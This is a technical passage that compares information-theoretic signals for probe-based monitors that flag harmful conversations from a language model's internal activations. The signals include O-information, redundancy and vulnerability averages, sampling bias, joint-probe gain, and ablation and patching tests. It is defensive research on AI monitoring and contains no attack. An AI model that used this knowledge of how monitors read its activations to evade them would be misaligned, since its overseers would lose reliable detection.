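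For three copies of a fair bit, TC is 2, DTC is 1 and the O-information Ω is +1. For an XOR triple, TC is 1, DTC is 2 and Ω is −1. O-information is always zero for two variables and equals the co-information for three. For n bits it ranges from −(n − 2) to n − 2, and only an n-bit XOR and n copies of a fair bit reach these limits. The usual extension of co-information to more variables behaves much worse, since its value for an n-bit XOR alternates between −1 and +1 as n grows.

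O-information needs only 2n + 1 entropies. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) describes it as giving up the detail of PID in order to handle larger systems. The lost detail matters most when the two tendencies cancel. These three groups of six heads, each holding a fair bit, all have an O-information of zero:

| Six heads | TC | DTC | Ω | TC + DTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one bit, plus a separate XOR triple | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
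| Three separate pairs of copies | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Six independent bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first group, the +1 from the copies cancels the −1 from the XOR triple, because the O-informations of independent subgroups add up. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* recommends reporting a measure of total strength, such as TC + DTC, next to Ω. That distinguishes the first group from six unrelated heads, but not from three separate pairs, where the only dependence is within each pair. Computing Ω for each set of three heads would distinguish these two cases, but it would require 20 calculations here and over 166 million for 1,000 heads.

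O-information also has no target. If three heads are copies of each other and have nothing to do with harm, Ω is +1 whether or not the harm label is in the group. It is more useful to ask how much Ω changes when the label joins. Bounoua, Franzese and Michiardi (2024), in *SΩI*, call a change of this kind a gradient. For a label Y, it works out as

Ω(X,Y) − Ω(X) = I(X;Y) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ;Y|X₋ⱼ).

This is zero for the three irrelevant copies, and for two components it is the co-information.

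O-information avoids one failure of the decomposition, which can count the averaging out of noise as interaction. In *Statistical Dark Matter*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) proved that if several variables are independent given a common cause, the O-information of the variables and the cause together equals the total correlation among the variables. Total correlation is never negative, so the O-information can't be negative either. Detectors with independent mistakes meet this condition, with the label as the common cause. The two witnesses have an O-information of +0.32 bits, even though MMI and BROJA also give them 0.21 bits of synergy.

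### Shannon invariants

O-information and conditional mutual information belong to a wider class, called Shannon invariants or Shannon observables, whose values depend only on entropies. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, found two that describe any number of sources. The average degree of redundancy is the number of sources that can each provide a typical piece of information about the target:

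r̄ = Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Y) / I(X;Y).

The average degree of vulnerability is the number of sources that a typical piece of information can't do without:

v̄ = Σⱼ I(Xⱼ;Y|X₋ⱼ) / I(X;Y).

Both proofs count atoms. The term I(Xᵢ;Y) contains every atom that source i provides on its own, so the sum in r̄ counts each atom once for every source that provides it. The term I(Xⱼ;Y|X₋ⱼ) contains every atom that disappears without source j, so the sum in v̄ counts each atom once for every source it depends on. Neither argument depends on the atoms' sizes, so the results hold under every measure that obeys the basic equations.

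| How the sources carry the target | r̄ | v̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 3 | 0 |
| XOR of three bits | 0 | 3 |
| Any two of three sources reveal it, but no single one does | 0 | 0 |
| One source carries everything | 1 | 1 |
| Two sources give one bit by XOR, and two others each carry a second bit | 1 | 1 |

With three or more sources, synergy and fragility are different. In the third row, no source is informative alone, yet removing any one of them loses no information. The last row is Gutknecht and colleagues' own example of a blind spot, where synergy and redundancy average out to the same values as purely unique information. Only a separate analysis of each pair reveals them.

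If no atom is negative, an r̄ below 1 proves that some synergy exists, and a v̄ above 1 proves that some information depends on at least two particular sources. Synergy can still exist when r̄ is 1 or more and v̄ is 1 or less.

The number of terms grows only linearly with the number of sources, and Gutknecht and colleagues applied the method to layers with up to 2,048 activations. But the joint term still involves every source at once. They avoided estimating it by treating the training images as the entire population, so the results describe how the network encodes those images, not new ones.

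Vulnerability may also be uninformative in wide layers. In an image-compressing network with a 128-unit bottleneck, it was about zero in every layer. The same would happen in a language model whenever a layer still identifies the prompt after any one component is removed, since that component then adds nothing about a label that depends on the prompt. When the behaviour is rare, small errors produce large swings in both measures, because their formulas divide by the total information, which can't exceed 0.0015 bits if one conversation in 10,000 is harmful.

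### Sampling bias

Avoiding the choice of measure doesn't avoid estimation error. Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, showed that counting makes unrelated variables look synergistic. For three variables with K₁, K₂ and K₃ possible values, their approximation simplifies to a bias of

−(K₁ − 1)(K₂ − 1)(K₃ − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

With ten bins for each of two heads, a yes-or-no label and 1,000 conversations, this error is −0.058 bits, about the same size as the false synergy in a full decomposition. With many bins, the error can be much larger than the true value. Gehlen and colleagues simulated three independent variables with 50 bins each and 10,000 samples, and got an average of −3.11 bits, when the true value was zero and the lowest possible value was −5.64.

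Their correction removes only part of the bias. In a simulation that matched a health study of 1,684 people, with ten bins per variable, the correction moved the average for independent variables from −0.377 to −0.142. With too few samples for the number of bins, it could make the estimate worse. They conclude that researchers still need a baseline from simulations of independent variables with the same sample size and bins.

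*Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* reports that two corrections for the decomposition itself worked well once the sample exceeded 4 × (target values) × (bins per source)², which is 800 conversations in the ten-bin example with a yes-or-no label. The advantage of O-information is therefore that it extends to more variables, not that it is easier to estimate for two heads and a label.

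Gaussian estimates tend to err in the other direction. *Statistical Dark Matter* fitted models with only pairwise dependences to generated data with more complex ones. The fitted models reproduced the averages and covariances to within about 1%, but had higher O-information and lower total strength, which indicates that they had lost synergy. The loss grew with the number of variables. Two teams could disagree about the sign of Ω because one used binned counts and the other used a Gaussian formula.

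A negative O-information isn't remarkable in itself, either. When the same researchers drew systems of eight Gaussian variables at random, fewer than one in 1,000 had a positive value. Nobody yet knows whether large real systems also tend to be negative, but a builder who finds net synergy among eight heads should at least compare the value with those of random systems of the same size.

### Newer estimators

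Recent methods are designed to work without bins or Gaussian assumptions. Bounoua and colleagues train a single network to remove noise from the variables, with and without access to the other variables, and calculate TC and DTC from the differences between its predictions. They tested the method on ten variables of up to 20 numbers each, using 100,000 training samples. Its estimates stayed close to the true O-information, while four alternatives that added up separate estimates of mutual information did poorly, especially on synergistic systems. The estimated gradients were somewhat biased but correctly showed which variables were synergistic.

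*FMMI* (2025) extends a related technique, flow matching, to O-information. *Modeling Higher-Order Brain Interactions via a Multi-View Information Bottleneck Framework* (2026) uses another estimator, based on a generalisation of Shannon entropy, because direct estimation takes a lot of computation when there are many brain regions.

A language model's layer is much larger than these test systems. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) estimates mutual information for images of 784 pixels from about 10,000 samples, but this works only if a few hidden dimensions can capture the dependence. That may well be true of the dependence between activations and a harm label, but the builder would have to check. The paper also notes that no estimator is unbiased for every distribution.

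Scalable measures can also depend on the disputed choice of how to define redundancy. *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems* (Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that separates synergy-like information from the rest in large Gaussian systems, instead of giving only the balance between synergy and redundancy. The measure generalises BROJA's minimisation to targets with several parts, so anyone who rejects BROJA's assumptions has reason to reject this measure too.

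### Usable information

All the quantities above assume an observer who can extract everything the activations contain. Usable information counts only what a stated family of decoders can extract. Xu and colleagues proposed it in 2020 under the name V-information, where V is the family:

I_V(X→Y) = H(Y) − min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(y|x).

Here f(y|x) is the probability that decoder f assigns to the correct label. The family must include decoders that ignore X and always predict the base rate, so the result can't be negative. The result can't exceed the mutual information, and equals it if the family contains a perfect decoder.

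In the lying example, the two heads provide no usable information to a logistic probe but 1 bit to a probe that also receives their product, so the result has a fixed meaning only if the builder names the probe family. Processing can increase usable information, as when a layer makes a signal readable by a simple probe. Processing can never increase mutual information, which makes mutual information a poor guide to which layer to monitor.

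### The joint-probe comparison

The simplest version for a monitor is to compare a joint probe with the best probe on a single component:

gain = loss of the best single probe − loss of the joint probe,

where the loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the true label. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the labelled conversations into training, selection and test sets, and keep all the tokens of a conversation in the same set.
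2. Train a probe on each component, and use the selection set to choose the best one.
3. Train a joint probe on two components, with their products as extra inputs, and use the selection set to choose the pair.
4. Compare the best single probe with the best joint probe on the test set.

Choosing the pair on the test set would inflate the gain, because one of many useless pairs would do well by luck.

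With ideal probes, the gain from using both components instead of the better one is I(X₁,X₂;Y) − max{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}, which equals the synergy plus the smaller of the two unique atoms. It can exceed the synergy because a second component can help by carrying information the first lacks. MMI defines synergy by the same formula, which gives the highest value in the admissible range, but calling it a gain doesn't imply anything about how the components interact.

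A further test can show whether they do. Within each label, the builder shuffles the second component's activations among the conversations and repeats the comparison. This preserves what each component reveals alone but breaks any other connection between them. These are the results for two components, in bits:

| System | Gain, ideal probes | Gain, logistic probes | Gain after shuffling, ideal probes | Synergy under nonnegative measures |
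|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second detector copies the first (both 90% accurate) | 0 | 0 | 0.211 | 0 |
| Two 90% detectors with independent mistakes | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0 to 0.211 |
| Label records two independent bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| AND gate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.230 | 0.189 to 0.5 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If shuffling leaves the gain unchanged, the second component contributes separate evidence. If it reduces the gain, as with AND and XOR, the probe was using how the two components vary together. If it raises the gain, the components share errors and are poor backups for each other.

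An average in bits doesn't measure how well an alarm would work, so the builder should also compare the share of harmful conversations caught at the same false-alarm rate. For the two detectors with independent mistakes, the joint probe's advantage depends on that rate. At 1% false alarms, a joint probe that requires both detectors to fire catches 81% of harmful conversations, while a single detector that acts on a random tenth of its alarms catches 9%. At 10%, the best joint probe and the single detector both catch 90%.

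If a probe catches 80% of 50 harmful test conversations, the standard error of that rate is about 6 percentage points. With 500 conversations, it is about 2. The builder should also compare the joint probe with a probe on the whole layer. If the whole-layer probe does as well, there is no need to look for special pairs.

The comparison can still miss signals outside the chosen family of probes, and a weak single probe makes the gain look too large. But these flaws matter less here than in an estimate of synergy, because the builder intends to deploy the same probes.

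### Interventions

Researchers change a model's activations and observe its behaviour to find out whether the model uses the information that a probe reads. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average, and patching replaces it with the component's output on another input.

Changing components one at a time isn't enough. Suppose a model's refusals depend on two internal signals, both present in the current conversation. A researcher patches in activations from a conversation in which the signals are absent, and records whether the model's decision changes:

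| The model refuses if | First patched | Second patched | Both patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either signal is present | No change | No change | Change |
| Both signals are present | Change | Change | Change |
| Exactly one signal is present | Change | Change | No change |
| The first signal is present | Change | No change | Change |

In the first row, patching either signal alone makes it seem that neither matters, but each is a backup for the other. The third row is an XOR, where the second patch undoes the effect of the first. If both signals start out absent and the researcher patches them in, the results in the first two rows swap, so the experiment should run in both directions. Testing every pair takes a lot of compute, since 1,000 heads form 499,500 pairs.

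Gutknecht and colleagues compared vulnerability with the effects of ablation in a small digit classifier. They set the neurons in three five-neuron layers to zero, one at a time, and measured the loss of accuracy. Ablating neurons with higher vulnerability tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Training with a random neuron switched off each time cut vulnerability about a hundredfold. Ablating a neuron in those layers then reduced accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9% in the ordinary networks. This is good evidence that vulnerability predicts damage from ablation in small networks, but they didn't test ablating several neurons together.

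Ablation can also do damage when no information is lost. Other neurons may hold the same information, but the later layers' fixed weights may not be set up to use it. Replacing a component's output with zero can put the network in a state that no real input produces. A change in behaviour therefore shows that the network depends on the component, but not that it depends on the component's information about harm.

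### The decomposition as a scaffold

Riedl and Rosas argue in *Claims of emergence* that the decomposition is valuable even when nobody computes it, as what they call a scaffold that specifies what simpler tests capture. Their main example is a study of people answering questions with an AI's help, which measured ability rather than information. People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so the improvement wasn't just the AI's own knowledge or knowledge that both already had. People's ability to work with the AI was also statistically distinct from their ability to work alone, so Riedl and Rosas rule out the person's unique information and attribute what remains to synergy.

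Riedl and Rosas agree that mutual information, O-information and similar measures are useful, and don't want to replace them. But they argue that these measures, though they need less computation and data, are not enough on their own because they mix different phenomena. In their view, researchers need several tests to rule out alternative explanations, and need the vocabulary of unique, redundant and synergistic information to know which alternatives remain.

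The reply is convincing within its limits. The joint-probe gain is a good example, because a builder who doesn't distinguish unique information from synergy could easily mistake the gain for evidence of interaction. The three basic equations are enough to make that distinction, so the scaffold doesn't depend on any particular measure.

But the vocabulary still depends partly on how redundancy is defined. Riedl and Rosas call a system emergent only if it has synergistic information about the outcome, and describe this as a precise criterion. The two witnesses with independent mistakes meet it under BROJA but not under I_dep. The criterion gives a definite answer only when the admissible range for synergy excludes zero or contains only zero. Riedl and Rosas also define synergy to include knowledge that a person already had but expressed only after the AI's prompting. The word then covers both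 reminders and new ideas, which researchers studying human–AI teams might want to distinguish.

### Comparison on the five requirements

The table rates each signal on the five requirements for a monitor:

| Signal | Fixed meaning | Stability | Estimation error | Value for one input without the answer | Improvement on a plain probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID atoms | Only for a named measure | Depends on the measure | Large for synergy | No | Not shown |
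| Conditional mutual information | Yes, as a sum of two atoms | Continuous | Similar to synergy | No | Not shown |
| O-information | Yes, as a balance | Continuous | Needs a baseline of independent variables | Only if the label is left out, and then it doesn't measure harm | Not shown |
| r̄ and v̄ | Yes, as averages | Poor when total information is near zero | Large for wide layers | No | Not shown |
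| Joint-probe gain | Yes, for a named family of probes | Needs a new test after each model update | Easy to state from test data | No, but the joint probe gives a score | Measured directly |
| Interventions | Yes, for a named replacement | Depends on the replacement | Easy to state by repeating over inputs | Yes, with extra runs of the model | Not shown |
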